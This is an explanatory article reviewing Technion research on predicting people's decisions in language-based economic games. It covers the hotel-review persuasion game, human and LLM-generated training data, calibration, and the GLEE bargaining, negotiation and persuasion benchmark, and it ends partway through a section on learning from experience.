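# Roi Reichart and colleagues on using LLMs to predict human decisions in language-based economic games

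## What is the hotel game, and how well can people's choices in it be predicted from human data?

Language-based economic games are laboratory versions of everyday dealings such as selling, bargaining and recommending. Players write or read ordinary sentences, then make choices that earn them points or money. Researchers use these games to study how people respond to persuasion and, more recently, to test whether computers can predict those responses. Much of this work comes from the Technion in Haifa, where Roi Reichart studies natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and Moshe Tennenholtz works on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Since about 2020, they and their colleagues have collected data on people playing these games and trained models to predict the players' next moves. Later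 they began using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, both to stand in for people and to predict their choices.

Reichart and colleagues began their work on persuasion with a game about hotels. One player, the expert, acts as a travel agent who knows how good a hotel is and gains whenever the other player, the decision-maker, books it. The decision-maker knows only what is in the single guest review the expert sends. He books the hotel or stays at home, both players see the outcome, and the expert moves on to another hotel. The group calls this kind of game a language-based persuasion game, meaning a repeated game in which an informed player uses ordinary language to sway an uninformed player's choice.

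### Messages without words

Economists have studied informed senders and uninformed receivers for decades, mostly in models without language. In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982, messages cost nothing to send and commit nobody to anything. In Bayesian persuasion, a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, the sender commits in advance to a rule for which signal to send in which circumstances. In both models, a message's meaning depends only on when the sender uses it, so "A" and "B" work as well as a paragraph. This abstraction lets theorists solve for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own.

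A seller who profits from every sale, whatever the quality of the goods, would always send the message "this one is good" if buyers believed it. The message would then carry no information, and buyers would stop listening. In a single round the only equilibrium is therefore "babbling", where messages are uninformative, as *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) notes of a similar sales game. Repeating the game weakens the seller's incentive to mislead, because a seller with a bad reputation may lose later sales.

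In *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, Apel, Erev, Reichart and Tennenholtz (2020; journal version 2022) replaced the labels with real reviews from Booking.com. Real text makes the theory much harder. A review holds details that a score can't convey, but two readers may interpret the same phrase differently, and vague wording leaves more room to exaggerate. There is also no formula for turning a paragraph into a number. However, the expert has to send one of seven reviews that guests wrote, so she can't invent anything, and a very bad hotel may have no flattering review to send.

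### One round with numbers

Suppose a hotel's seven reviews have scores of 9.6, 9.2, 8.8, 7.9, 7.5, 6.7 and 5.8. The expert sees the texts and scores and sends one review to the decision-maker, who reads its text without the score. The mean score is 7.93, just below the threshold of 8 for a good hotel, so this hotel is a bad one. A greedy expert always sends the best review, here the 9.6. An honest expert sends the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one, here the 5.8.

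The expert earns one point if the decision-maker books and nothing otherwise. In the group's later app study, the decision-maker earns a point for booking a good hotel or turning down a bad one. If the 9.6 review persuades him to book, the greedy expert gets 1 and he gets 0. If he distrusts it and stays at home, the payoffs are reversed. The 5.8 review will probably keep him at home, which earns him the point and leaves the honest expert with nothing for this round. Her honesty may earn her points later, if he believes her when she has a good hotel to sell.

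The original game used a different payoff rule. After each booking, the computer drew one of the hotel's seven scores at random, and the decision-maker received that score minus 8. For this hotel, he would have a three-in-seven chance of gaining points, with payoffs from −2.2 to +1.6 and an average loss of 0.07 points. Staying at home always earned zero. Because the payoff from a booking depends on a random draw, it is noisy feedback on whether the choice was sensible.

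### What human pairs did

Apel and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired them at random. Each pair kept its roles for ten trials, with a new hotel in every trial. After attention checks and drop-outs, 408 usable pairs remained from 3,548 recruits for training the models, and 101 pairs remained from another 1,504 recruits for testing them. The test pairs saw a different set of ten hotels with similar score distributions, so the models were tested on both new people and new reviews.

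Six of the ten training hotels had a mean score above 8 and were worth booking. People booked 7.18 hotels on average, and 95.3% of people booked at least half. They booked more often when the review's hidden score was higher, so the text conveyed quality. As the game went on, experts exaggerated more and bookings declined slightly.

To compare this behaviour with theory, the researchers solved a simplified version of the game. In this version, the players make their choices for all ten hotels at once, earlier rounds have no effect, and the expert sends only the score of the chosen review. The decision-maker's payoff from a hotel is its mean score minus 8. The expert's best strategy is to send the same score for good and mediocre hotels, so that hotels with that score are still worth booking on average.

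In the training set, for instance, the expert sends a 9.6 for three hotels whose means are 7.44, 8.11 and 9.77. Their average is 8.44, so a decision-maker who sees a 9.6 should book, even though one of the three is below 8. She sends a 9.2 for five more hotels, which average 8.46 although two are below 8, and an 8.3 for a single hotel with a mean of 8.33. Only the worst hotel, with a mean of 4.17, goes unbooked. Its best review scores 6.3, and even if the expert sent a 6.3 for every hotel with such a review, those hotels would average only 6.97, too low for him to book. In equilibrium, the decision-maker books whenever the signal is above 8, and the expert sells nine of the ten hotels. Based on the means, his expected total is 3.95 points, compared with 5.88 if he knew which six hotels were good.

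For comparison, Apel and colleagues had sixty more pairs play the game without words, with the expert seeing seven scores and sending one of them. These experts were less inclined to send a score above 8 for the two mediocre hotels, whose means were 6.66 and 7.44, so they pooled less than the theory prescribes. Decision-makers there also booked too often after low scores. With verbal messages, both sides came closer to the equilibrium, as experts oversold the mediocre hotels and decision-makers turned down more of the weak reviews. Decision-makers still booked often when the hidden score was between 7 and 8, perhaps because wording is vaguer than a number and such a review can read like a better one.

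However, reading the praise may influence experts more than being able to send a vague message. In two other conditions, experts again read all the reviews but sent either a score alone or a review with its score. About 85% still chose something above 8 for the mediocre hotels, almost the same as with text alone. The results also fit the theory only loosely. The equilibrium has nine bookings in ten trials, while people made about seven, and it applies to a game without any history.

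### Predicting the choices

The researchers used machine learning because an equilibrium of a simplified game could not predict what a particular person would do after a particular review. A model received the reviews, choices and drawn scores from the first few trials of a game, along with the reviews from the remaining trials. It then predicted every remaining choice without feedback. The researchers split each game at ten points, from no completed trials to nine, which gave 1,010 test examples.

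The team represented the text in two ways. They devised 42 yes-or-no features by reading the training reviews, such as whether the positive part mentions the staff, whether the negative part contains words as strong as "awful", and how long each part is. They also used BERT, an early language model from Google, to turn each review into a long vector of numbers. Behavioural features recorded the decision-maker's earlier choices and their outcomes: a gain, a loss, a missed gain or an avoided loss. The predictors included a support vector machine, a simpler method that ignores order, and a Transformer, the architecture behind today's LLMs, which processes all the trials together. The best results came from an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps.

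| Predictor in Apel and colleagues | Accuracy per trial (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict "hotel" | 73.3 | 42.3 |
| LSTM, BERT text and behaviour | 62.6 | 51.5 |
| LSTM, hand-made text features and behaviour | 76.9 | 70.5 |
| LSTM, hand-made text features only | 78.8 | 72.0 |

The gain in accuracy over always predicting a booking is modest, at 3.6 percentage points with behavioural features and 5.5 without. Macro F1 is a better measure of what the models achieved, because it scores the two choices separately and averages the results, so always predicting a booking does badly on it. The choice of measure also matters when predicting a person's overall booking rate. Predicting the average rate for everybody gave as small an error as the best model, since most people are close to the average, but the models were far better at identifying the people who aren't.

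Two results in the table are surprising. The hand-made features beat BERT by a wide margin, perhaps partly because the training set contained only 70 different reviews. The LSTM also did slightly better without the decision-maker's past behaviour. Other models gained a little from it, and Apel and colleagues call the evidence on whether it helps mixed. In this experiment, the current review was more useful for prediction than the person's past behaviour. The most influential features were very strong praise, an explicit statement that nothing was wrong with the hotel, a complaint about the room, and negative words of middling strength. These are correlations, as the researchers point out, and some other property of the reviews could explain them.

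A good predictor of people's choices can also help the seller decide which review to send. In *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games*, Raifer, Rotman and colleagues (2021) built an automatic seller that chooses each review by searching ahead through possible reviews and predicted replies. Against six simulated decision-makers, it sold an average of 7.02 hotels out of ten, compared with 6.89 for a seller that always sent the highest-scoring review.

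### Experts the model has never met

The problem is harder for a booking site when a new hotel owner arrives with a new way of selling, because the site has no data yet on how customers react to it. In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2023, final version 2025), Shapira, Madmon and colleagues treated this as off-policy evaluation, testing a predictor on people who faced experts whose strategies were absent from its training data.

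This required experts whose strategies the researchers knew exactly, so they used bots. Each bot follows a decision tree with at most two levels of questions. It can check whether the current hotel is good, whether the previous one was, whether the decision-maker booked last time, and whether he has earned more points than he has made bookings. Depending on the answers, it sends the best review, the worst, or the one closest to the mean. Combining these questions and reviews gives 1,179 strategies, from which the team picked six for training and six very different ones for testing. The greedy and honest experts were in the training group. One of the test bots takes advantage of its good reputation by sending the best review if the decision-maker booked last time and the one closest to the mean if he did not.

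People played against the bots in a phone app with 1,068 hotels, about half of them good. To move on to the next bot, a player had to reach a target of 8 to 10 points, depending on the bot, in a ten-round game. The dataset holds 87,204 decisions by the 245 people who beat all six of their bots. Of these people, 210 played against the training group of bots and 35 against the test group. At least half of the 245 were students who received course credit. The dataset excludes players who gave up, so it overrepresents persistent people.

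New bot strategies made prediction slightly harder. An LSTM trained on data from 34 people in both cases reached 81.8% accuracy when the training and test players had faced the same bots, and 80.2% when they had faced different bots.

### A simulated decision-maker

To prepare the predictor for unfamiliar experts, Shapira and colleagues added artificial data. They wrote a simple simulated decision-maker and let it play against bots drawn at random from all 1,179 strategies. In every round it picks one of four rules by lottery:

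- Trustful: book only if, over the last few rounds, the reviews gave an accurate picture of the hotels.
- Language-based: book if an LLM, reading the review, gives it a score of at least 8.
- Random: toss a coin.
- Oracle: make the correct choice.

The oracle stands for learning. Its probability starts at zero against each new bot, while the other three rules share the lottery, equally in the version that worked best. After every round the simulation shrinks the probabilities of those three rules slightly and hands the difference to the oracle. After $T$ rounds they are

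$$p_i^T = p_i\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\gamma_i^t\right)\ \text{ for } i=1,2,3, \qquad p_0^T = 1-\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i^T .$$

Here $p_i$ is the starting probability of rule $i$, and $p_0^T$ is the probability of the oracle. The shrinkage $\gamma_i^t$ is a random number between $-\eta/10$ and $\eta$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of improvement. Because $\gamma$ is occasionally negative, the player sometimes gets a little worse, as people do. On average it improves, and the oracle's probability slowly approaches 1. With the chosen $\eta = 0.01$, the average shrinkage is 0.45% a round, so the oracle's probability is only about 4% after ten rounds, and about 36% after a hundred if the probabilities carry over between games with the same bot. The simulated player repeats the ten-round game until it scores at least 9 points, then meets the next bot.

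In each pass through the training data, the predictor learned first from simulated players and then from human ones. Four simulated players per human worked better than fewer or than ten.

### How much the simulation helped

Across all test decisions, the simulated data raised the LSTM's accuracy from 82.6% to 83.6%. A baseline based only on how most people had responded to the same review reached 77.4%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier study's 76.9%, because the payoffs differ and the model now had all the information up to the round it was predicting. The test also reused the training hotels, so it measures how well prediction carries over to new experts and new people, but provides little evidence about new reviews.

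The paper's headline figure is an improvement of 7.1% on the hardest 15% of cases. To find the hard cases, Shapira and colleagues trained the LSTM without simulation 15 times from different random starting weights and took the decisions on which the 15 copies did not all agree, 2,350 out of 15,625. Training with simulation raised accuracy on those decisions from 53.7% to 60.8%, a gain of 7.1 percentage points. This accounts for nearly all of the improvement, which is about one point across all cases. The choice of cases somewhat exaggerates the benefit, since these are the decisions on which the model without simulation was least stable. On the cases that were hard for the LSTM trained with simulation, the gain was 4.3 points. Still, accuracy on hard cases rose for every type of model they tried and against each of the six test bots, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

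When the simulated player did not improve over time ($\eta = 0$), its data neither helped nor hurt. The team also removed rules one by one and measured what percentage of the full simulation's benefit remained. The oracle alone gave 28.8%, compared with 70.9% when combined with the language-based rule and 71.5% with the trustful rule. Combining all three gave 89.2%, and adding coin tosses restored the full benefit. Coin tosses without the language-based or trustful rule gave 10.9%.

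The app data give some support to the assumption that people improve, because players made more correct choices as they approached the game in which they beat a bot. Part of that rise would appear even if players didn't improve, since the last game is a win by definition and the data leave out players who never beat a bot.

An LSTM trained only on simulated players reached 78.6% accuracy, barely above the majority baseline, so simulated players could not replace human ones. But adding one simulated player for each human in the training data improved predictions about 30% as much as doubling the number of human participants would have, at almost no cost.

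The simulated player that behaved most like people was not the most useful for training the predictor. Shapira and colleagues compared how often people and simulated players booked after a given review, and after a given pair of previous rounds. The language-based rule combined with the oracle matched people best, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.79. The full simulation produced better training data, but its correlations were lower, at 0.79 and 0.65. They guess that the coin tosses in the full simulation, which don't resemble human behavior, keep the predictor from relying too heavily on any one pattern.

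## Can LLM-generated players replace human participants as training data?

In Shapira and colleagues' app study, the simulated decision-maker followed rules the researchers had written, and an LLM only scored the reviews. In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs make the decisions themselves, playing the hotel game from start to finish, then trained a predictor of human choices on the results. They first posted the study in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in July 2026. The study's main claim is that training on LLM-generated players can "even outperform" training on real people.

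The method is appealing because it is cheap and fast. Collecting the human data required a purpose-built app and took about six months in 2022, and some participants stopped paying attention. Generating one LLM player cost about 50 cents through Google's paid service, or took 7.5 minutes on a server with eight powerful graphics processors. At that rate, generating the team's 4,177 players from its best model took about three weeks.

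### How the players were made

The five LLMs were Google's Chat-Bison and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B, and two sizes of Meta's Llama-3, 70B and 8B. Numbers ending in B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are weak evidence about newer models.

Each LLM-generated player received nearly the same instructions as the people using the app and faced the same six bots. It answered "Go" or "Don't Go" to each review and played two games against each bot, or one if it reached the target score in the first.

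A model that receives the same prompt thousands of times may produce thousands of similar players. To vary them, the team began each prompt with one of eight one-sentence personas. Two described an optimist and a pessimist, and the other six described people who cared especially about price, facilities, the room, location, staff or cleanliness. In a test with Chat-Bison, training on players with a mix of personas reached a given accuracy with fewer players than training on players from the plain prompt, and the difference grew as the required accuracy rose.

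The players' choices are not always sensible. In the paper's sample conversation, a player told to care about price reads a review with complaints about a faulty key card, a dark bathroom and a morning without water, then books the hotel and earns nothing.

The team then trained an LSTM, the same kind of small neural network as in the earlier studies, on the LLM-generated choices. They tested it on 100 people drawn at random from the 210 who had beaten all six bots, leaving 110 whose choices could train a rival predictor. They averaged the results over 50 such draws. They counted only the first two games against each bot, because people answered faster in later games and may have been paying less attention. Training and testing used the same bots, so this was not off-policy evaluation. Three other kinds of predictor gave the same overall result, but the LSTM was the most accurate.

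### A player without a memory

Much of the hotel game is reading reviews, so an LLM might produce useful data just by recognising praise and complaints. To test this, Shapira and colleagues built a sentiment baseline, a simulated player that judges each review and ignores everything that happened before.

To build a baseline, the researchers asked Qwen, the best of the five LLMs at generating players, to score each review, and recorded the probability it gave to each possible score. For every decision, the baseline draws a score from those probabilities and books the hotel if the score is above 8. If Qwen gives a review a 60% chance of scoring above 8, the baseline has a 60% chance of booking each time it sees that review. That chance stays the same even if the same expert has just misled it five times in a row, whereas a person or an LLM-generated player can stop trusting her.

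The table shows how accurately the LSTM predicted real people after training on different numbers of simulated players. Because of the cost, the team did not generate 4,096 players with every model.

| Source of the training data | 64 players (%) | 256 players (%) | 1,024 players (%) | 4,096 players (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-72B | 77.12 | 77.72 | 78.63 | 79.08 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.13 | 76.67 | 77.34 | – |
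| Chat-Bison | 73.65 | 74.72 | 75.75 | 76.04 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.84 | 75.53 | 75.74 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.04 | 71.72 | 71.54 | 71.93 |
| Sentiment baseline | 76.40 | 76.38 | 76.67 | 76.59 |

Training on the 110 people gave just under 78% accuracy. Bookings outnumber refusals in the hotel data by about 1.4 to 1, so always predicting a booking would be right about 58% of the time.

### Thousands of players against 110 people

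The headline claim is true for Qwen, where training on 4,096 generated players gave accuracy about one and a half percentage points higher than training on the 110 people. Shapira and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy mainly to the larger volume of data. With 128 Qwen players, accuracy was 77.35%, slightly below the human result, and matching that result took about 256 players. Per player, the human data was therefore slightly more useful.

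Nobody knows how well a predictor trained on 4,096 people would do, since the dataset has only 210. The practical advantage of synthetic players is that generating another thousand costs much less than recruiting another thousand people. But the gains shrink as more players are added, and going from 2,048 to 4,096 Qwen players added only 0.23 points.

Generating more players also helps only with some LLMs. Thousands of Llama-3-8B players were no more useful than dozens, and adding players did not help with Llama-3-70B either, although that model is almost as large as Qwen. At the largest dataset sizes tested, three of the five LLMs produced worse training data than the sentiment baseline, and only Qwen's data beat the data from the 110 people.

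This is a problem for anyone hoping to do without human participants, because the researchers could tell that Qwen was the right choice by testing against human decisions. Simple checks on the players' behaviour might not have identified Qwen as the best choice. Chat-Bison was much easier to persuade than people, but the other four LLMs, including Llama-3-8B, booked about as often as people did against each expert.

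Training on human and LLM-generated players together worked better than training on either alone. Adding Qwen players to the 110 people raised accuracy to 79.5%, and smaller human samples benefited too. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a team that already has human data gains more from adding LLM-generated players than from recruiting more people. Their evidence covers only samples of up to 110 people.

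### When 90% doesn't mean 90%

Accuracy measures only how often predictions are right, but many uses of a predictor also depend on the probabilities it assigns. A booking site that wants to estimate how many customers a seller will disappoint needs probabilities it can add up. Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and how often the events happen.

Suppose a predictor gives a 90% chance of booking for each of 100 decisions, and people book in 75 of them. For each of another 100 decisions it gives 60%, and people book in 55. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the average calibration error is 10 points, or 0.10. A second predictor that gave 75% and 55% would have no calibration error but the same accuracy, because both predictors put the chance of booking above 50% in every decision.

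Predictors trained only on LLM-generated players had a larger calibration error than the one trained on people, whichever LLM generated the players. The LLMs that produced the most accurate predictors also produced the better calibrated ones. Shapira and colleagues suggest that LLM-generated players follow patterns that people do not fully share. A predictor can learn the general pattern from these players and still misjudge how reliably people follow it.

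Training on a mix of human and LLM-generated data gave the lowest calibration error, lower than training on human data alone. A team with little human data could instead use it after training to adjust the predictor's probabilities.

### Teaching the model with human choices

The team also used the 110 people's games more thoroughly by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on them, which means continuing the model's training on that data. Llama-3-8B was the weakest of the five data generators, so it had plenty of room for improvement.

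The fine-tuned model can predict people directly. It receives the history of a game and the current review, and the researchers treat its answer as a forecast of the person's choice. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of these forecasts from 74.7% to 79.6%. Even without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B predicted people more accurately than a predictor trained on the players it generated, which was only about 72% accurate.

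After fine-tuning on the 110 people, the model can also generate new players. An LSTM trained only on these generated players reached 80.1%, the highest accuracy in the study. Training the LSTM directly on the 110 people gave just under 78%, and adding players generated by the much larger Qwen raised this to 79.5%. Fine-tuning probably helps because it combines the LLM's existing knowledge of language with the habits of real players, and the LLM can then generate as many training examples as needed.

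In a last variant, the researchers used the human data twice, first to fine-tune Llama-3-8B and then as part of the LSTM's training data. Accuracy stayed at 80.1%, but calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.08. The human games therefore still held useful information for calibration, even after the LLM had learned from them.

"Replace" is too strong a word for these results. *Strategic Generative AI for Machine Learning in Economic Environments* (2025), a Technion document, describes the study as showing that LLM-generated data can "replace or augment" human data, but the evidence for augmenting is much better. Adding human games improved the weakest generator by about eight points, produced the most accurate predictor and corrected much of its calibration error. Qwen's players can substitute for a modest human sample if only accuracy matters, but checking whether they do still requires collecting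 human choices. *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper* (2025), an MIT paper about LLM simulations in economics, similarly advises against replacing human experiments entirely.

### Does history matter more than sentiment?

Shapira and colleagues argue that people's choices in this game depend above all on interaction history, the earlier rounds between the same two players. One piece of evidence is that Qwen's players, which could respond to earlier rounds, gave 79.08%, while the sentiment baseline, which used the same LLM, gave 76.59%.

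The gap is real but fairly small. Always predicting a booking would score about 58%, and training on players that only read the current review already brings most of the improvement over that baseline. This does not fit well with the claim that history is the dominant factor. The results better support the narrower claim that responding well to history separates the best synthetic players from adequate ones.

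The researchers also compared how synthetic players and people behaved. They first sorted decisions into five groups by the review's hidden score and calculated how often players booked in each group. They then sorted the same decisions by what had happened in the previous two rounds. In each of those rounds, a player had either booked or stayed at home and had been either right or wrong, which gives 16 combinations from the third round on, four for the second round and one for the first, or 21 in all.

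The more closely an LLM's players resembled people in their response to history, the more accurate the predictor trained on them. The opposite was true for sentiment, where players with a more human-like response to review scores gave worse training data. The comparison rests on seven sources of data: the five LLMs, the fine-tuned Llama and the sentiment baseline. All seven scored above about 0.94 on both measures of similarity to people, where 1 is a perfect match. One or two unusual models could produce a trend in so small a set, and the researchers caution that the trend probably looks linear because the range of similarities is so narrow.

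The rule-based simulation in Shapira and colleagues' app study also suggests otherwise, since the version that trained the best predictor was not the one that behaved most like people. Resembling people may help, but it isn't the only thing that makes training data useful.

An experiment on the players' memory provides more direct evidence, because the researchers varied only how much of the game history was available. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and used it to generate players, giving it the last round, the last two rounds or the whole history. They chose a small model on the assumption that it has less general knowledge to fall back on and must rely on the history it is given. Predictors trained on players with shorter memories were less accurate. This result comes from one model, but it suggests that people's choices depend on more than the last round or two.

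These findings seem to conflict with those of Apel and colleagues, whose LSTM did slightly better without the decision-maker's past behaviour. But in their task, the model predicted the remaining rounds without feedback, and the experts were people who could change their approach at any time. A bot that follows a fixed rule gives players something consistent to learn, which probably makes earlier rounds more informative.

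### The honest expert

The value of history should also depend on who is sending the reviews, and the results for individual experts support this. The sentiment baseline did worse than training on Qwen's players for five of the six expert bots. For the sixth, the honest expert, it did better than training on either Qwen's players or the 110 people. Her choice of review reflects the hotel's quality, so a decision-maker who has come to trust her only needs to tell praise from complaint, which is what the baseline does.

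People were also much easier to predict against her, with accuracy of roughly 85% to 86%. Accuracy was lowest, in the low seventies, against a bot that sends an average review after a booking and the best review after a refusal. The bot's choice of review doesn't depend on whether the hotel is good, so its reviews are a poor guide to quality.

Qwen's players did especially well as training data for the greedy expert. This case matters in practice because she also won the most bookings from both people and LLMs. For every expert, training on Qwen's players gave better predictions than training on 32 people. Training on games with all six experts also helped, even when the aim was to predict choices against only one.

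### A test outside the hotel

The researchers also tested the method on a persuasion game from GLEE, their framework of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. In this game, an LLM seller recommends products to the same buyer for 20 rounds. It writes its own messages, whereas the hotel expert has to choose among existing reviews.

The hand-made features for hotel reviews don't suit free text of this kind, so the team used two other predictors, XGBoost and TabSTAR. XGBoost is based on decision trees, and TabSTAR is designed for tables that contain text. The team trained both on games between two LLMs and tested them on 90 games with human buyers. For comparison, they trained the predictors on 72 of the human games at a time and tested them on the remaining 18.

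Buyers in GLEE's data made 11.8 purchases for every refusal, so a predictor could be right about 92% of the time by always predicting a purchase, without learning anything about buyers. The researchers therefore used AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen purchase than to a randomly chosen refusal. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

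Training on 1,024 LLM games beat training on the 72 human games when the predictor could see the last four, six or eight rounds, but not clearly when it saw only two. TabSTAR did better than XGBoost throughout. The scores were modest, from a little above 0.5 to somewhat over 0.7. The test also has few of the cases that matter most, since only about 140 of the 1,800 human decisions would be refusals at the ratio above.

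This comparison again uses far more synthetic games than human ones, about 14 times as many. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this, describing 1,024 games as the point at which cheap data makes up for its "lower fidelity". They found that point by testing on people. The result shows that the approach can work beyond hotel reviews, in another persuasion game.

### Limits and misuse

The study covers only persuasion games, which Shapira and colleagues call restrictive. It also uses only six expert strategies, because adding more would have required collecting more human data. The six do vary, since two ignore both the hotel's quality and the history, two respond only to quality, and two react to earlier rounds. But two examples can't represent every way a seller might react to a customer. The researchers also don't know when or why LLM-generated data fails, and they regard the results for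 individual experts as only a first step towards an answer.

Reichart and colleagues see an ethical benefit in needing fewer participants, since there is less personal data to protect. They also warn that better prediction of people's choices could serve malicious purposes, and they call for clear ethical guidelines. In the hotel game, for example, the expert profits even when people book bad hotels. A seller with the same incentive who could predict which review would persuade a particular customer could use that knowledge against him.

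## Do LLMs bargain, negotiate and persuade as people do?

Most economic dealings give both sides more room to talk and make offers than the hotel game does. To compare LLMs with people in such dealings, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) built *GLEE* (Games in Language-based Economic Environments), a framework of two-player games in which players can write their own messages. They call the player who moves first Alice and the other player Bob.

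### Three games

In bargaining, Alice and Bob divide a sum of money. Alice proposes a split, and if Bob rejects it, he makes the next proposal. The money loses value with each round, often faster for one player than for the other, and both get nothing if they never agree.

In negotiation, Alice owns a product, and she and Bob take turns proposing a price. If they agree, Alice gains the price minus what the product is worth to her, and Bob gains what it is worth to him minus the price. Delay does not reduce either player's gain.

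The persuasion game resembles the hotel game. In each of 20 rounds, Alice learns whether a product is good or bad and tries to sell it to Bob at a fixed price. She earns the same from every sale, while Bob gains from good products and loses money on bad ones.

The researchers varied whether players know each other's preferences, whether they can write freely or only send offers and yes-or-no recommendations, and how long bargaining and negotiation last. In persuasion, Bob is either one buyer who remembers every round or a series of one-time buyers who see only summary statistics. Combined with different sums, valuations and rates of decay, these rules give 1,320 configurations.

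Self-gain is what one player earns. The other two measures describe the outcome for both:

| Game | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Sum of both shares, after the loss from delay | $1-4(p-\tfrac12)^2$, where $p$ is Alice's share |
| Negotiation | 1 if they trade at a price between their valuations, or don't trade when Alice values the product at least as much as Bob; otherwise 0 | $1-4\left(\frac{\text{price}-\text{midpoint}}{M}\right)^2$, where the midpoint lies halfway between the valuations and $M$ sets the scale of prices |
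| Persuasion | Share of good products that Bob buys | Share of bad products that Bob declines |

Players can score high on fairness and still have a bad outcome. Suppose Alice's money keeps 90% of its value from one round to the next and Bob's keeps 80%. If they agree on an even split in round three, fairness is 1, but efficiency is only 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.64, or about 0.73. If they never agree, both get nothing, so efficiency is 0 but fairness is still 1.

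### A benchmark for bargaining

Ariel Rubinstein worked out in 1982 how two perfectly rational players would bargain if there were no deadline and each knew how quickly the other's money lost value. Let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be the fractions of value that Alice's and Bob's money keeps each round. Alice gets a share $x$ when she proposes, and Bob gets a share $y$ when he proposes.

Bob accepts Alice's offer if it is worth at least as much as waiting a round and proposing himself, so she leaves him exactly $\delta_B y$. By the same reasoning, he would leave her $\delta_A x$. This gives $x = 1-\delta_B y$ and $y = 1-\delta_A x$, and therefore

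$$x=\frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\delta_B}.$$

With $\delta_A = 0.9$ and $\delta_B = 0.8$, Alice's share is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71. Bob accepts the remaining 0.29 at once, because the 0.36 he could get next round is worth 0.29 to him now. If he were as patient as Alice, her share would fall to 0.53. The split depends only on the players' patience and who goes first, so they have no use for messages.

### What changes when LLMs play

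The researchers had each of 13 LLMs from 2024 and 2025 play against every other model and against itself, for a total of 80,100 games and 587,000 decisions. Since no model played every configuration, they used linear regression to separate the effects of the rules from those of the players.

Free text had opposite effects in two of the games. In persuasion, it lowered efficiency by 9 to 19 percentage points compared with yes-or-no recommendations, depending on the other rules, and fairness by 2 to 22 points. In bargaining, it raised both, but by less than 2 points. Shapira and colleagues hypothesize that free text mainly adds noise in persuasion, because a seller can build trust just by recommending good products and not bad ones. In bargaining, they suggest, there is no fact to be honest about, and language helps the players coordinate.

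In negotiation, free text made little consistent difference. Telling players each other's valuations mattered much more, and raised efficiency by 7 to 13 points. In bargaining, telling players how quickly the other's money loses value lowered both efficiency and fairness. According to the researchers' own figures, this extra information also lowered efficiency by 2.9 points and fairness by 3.8 in 12-round games without messages, which contradicts their suggestion that the effect occurs only when players can write messages.

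No LLM was best against every opponent. In bargaining, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average as the second mover, but the first mover that earned the most against it was Mistral Large, one of the weakest first movers overall.

### People against one LLM

To compare LLMs with people, the researchers recruited 3,405 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who all played against Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that was cheap to run and had performed well. The games covered 195 configurations and included at least 1,640 bargaining games, 1,190 negotiation games and 450 persuasion games. Participants earned an average of about $12 an hour, half of it as a bonus that depended on results.

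About 27% of the people who started failed an attention check, and the researchers discarded their games. One check, after the game, asked bargainers how fast money had lost its value, and 23% of them answered wrongly. The remaining bargainers are therefore unusually attentive to this rate, the detail that matters most in the theory.

The table shows self-gain relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same role, which counts as zero.

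| Role | People | The other 12 LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first mover | +6.6 | −6.9 to +1.4 |
| Bargaining, second mover | −17.1 | −1.5 to +2.6 |
| Negotiation, seller | −26.6 | +2.1 to +4.0 |
| Negotiation, buyer | −14.5 | +2.9 to +5.3 |
| Persuasion, seller | +20.5 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| Persuasion, buyer | +54.8 | +9.7 to +28.3 |

In each of the six roles, people did either better than every LLM or worse than every LLM. The margins of error for people are about 1 point in bargaining and negotiation, 4 points for the seller in persuasion and 9 points for the buyer, so chance doesn't explain the gaps.

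A more serious problem is that the human figures come only from games against Gemini, while the LLM figures come from games against 13 models. The regression corrects for this by assuming that facing Gemini raises or lowers every player's gain by the same amount. But the games between LLMs show that results depend on the particular pairing. People may sell well to Gemini and haggle badly with it, but do quite differently against Claude or other people.

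### Does the first offer explain it?

The researchers attribute the bargaining results to anchoring, the tendency to judge later numbers by the first one mentioned. When an LLM made the first offer to a person, the correlation between that offer and the LLM's final payoff was 0.63. When a person made the first offer to an LLM, the correlation was 0.18. Shapira and colleagues conclude that first offers influence people more than they influence LLMs.

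This could explain why people did badly as second movers, but not why they did well as first movers. If a first offer has little influence on Gemini, a person can't gain much by anchoring it. Alice also makes the first offer in negotiation, yet people fell further behind the LLMs as Alice than as Bob.

A simpler explanation for the high correlation could be that people often accept the first offer, which makes the offer and the final payoff the same whether or not the offer changed what they thought was reasonable. Accepting quickly would make sense when money loses value each round and the average bonus, in one sample game, is 15 cents. Testing for anchoring would require randomly assigning high and low first offers and comparing how people and several LLMs respond.

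### Learning from experience

Two studies outside the GLEE project tested whether LLMs respond to experience as people do. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also the model that GLEE's participants played against. Horowitz and Plonsky both work in Reichart's faculty at the Technion.

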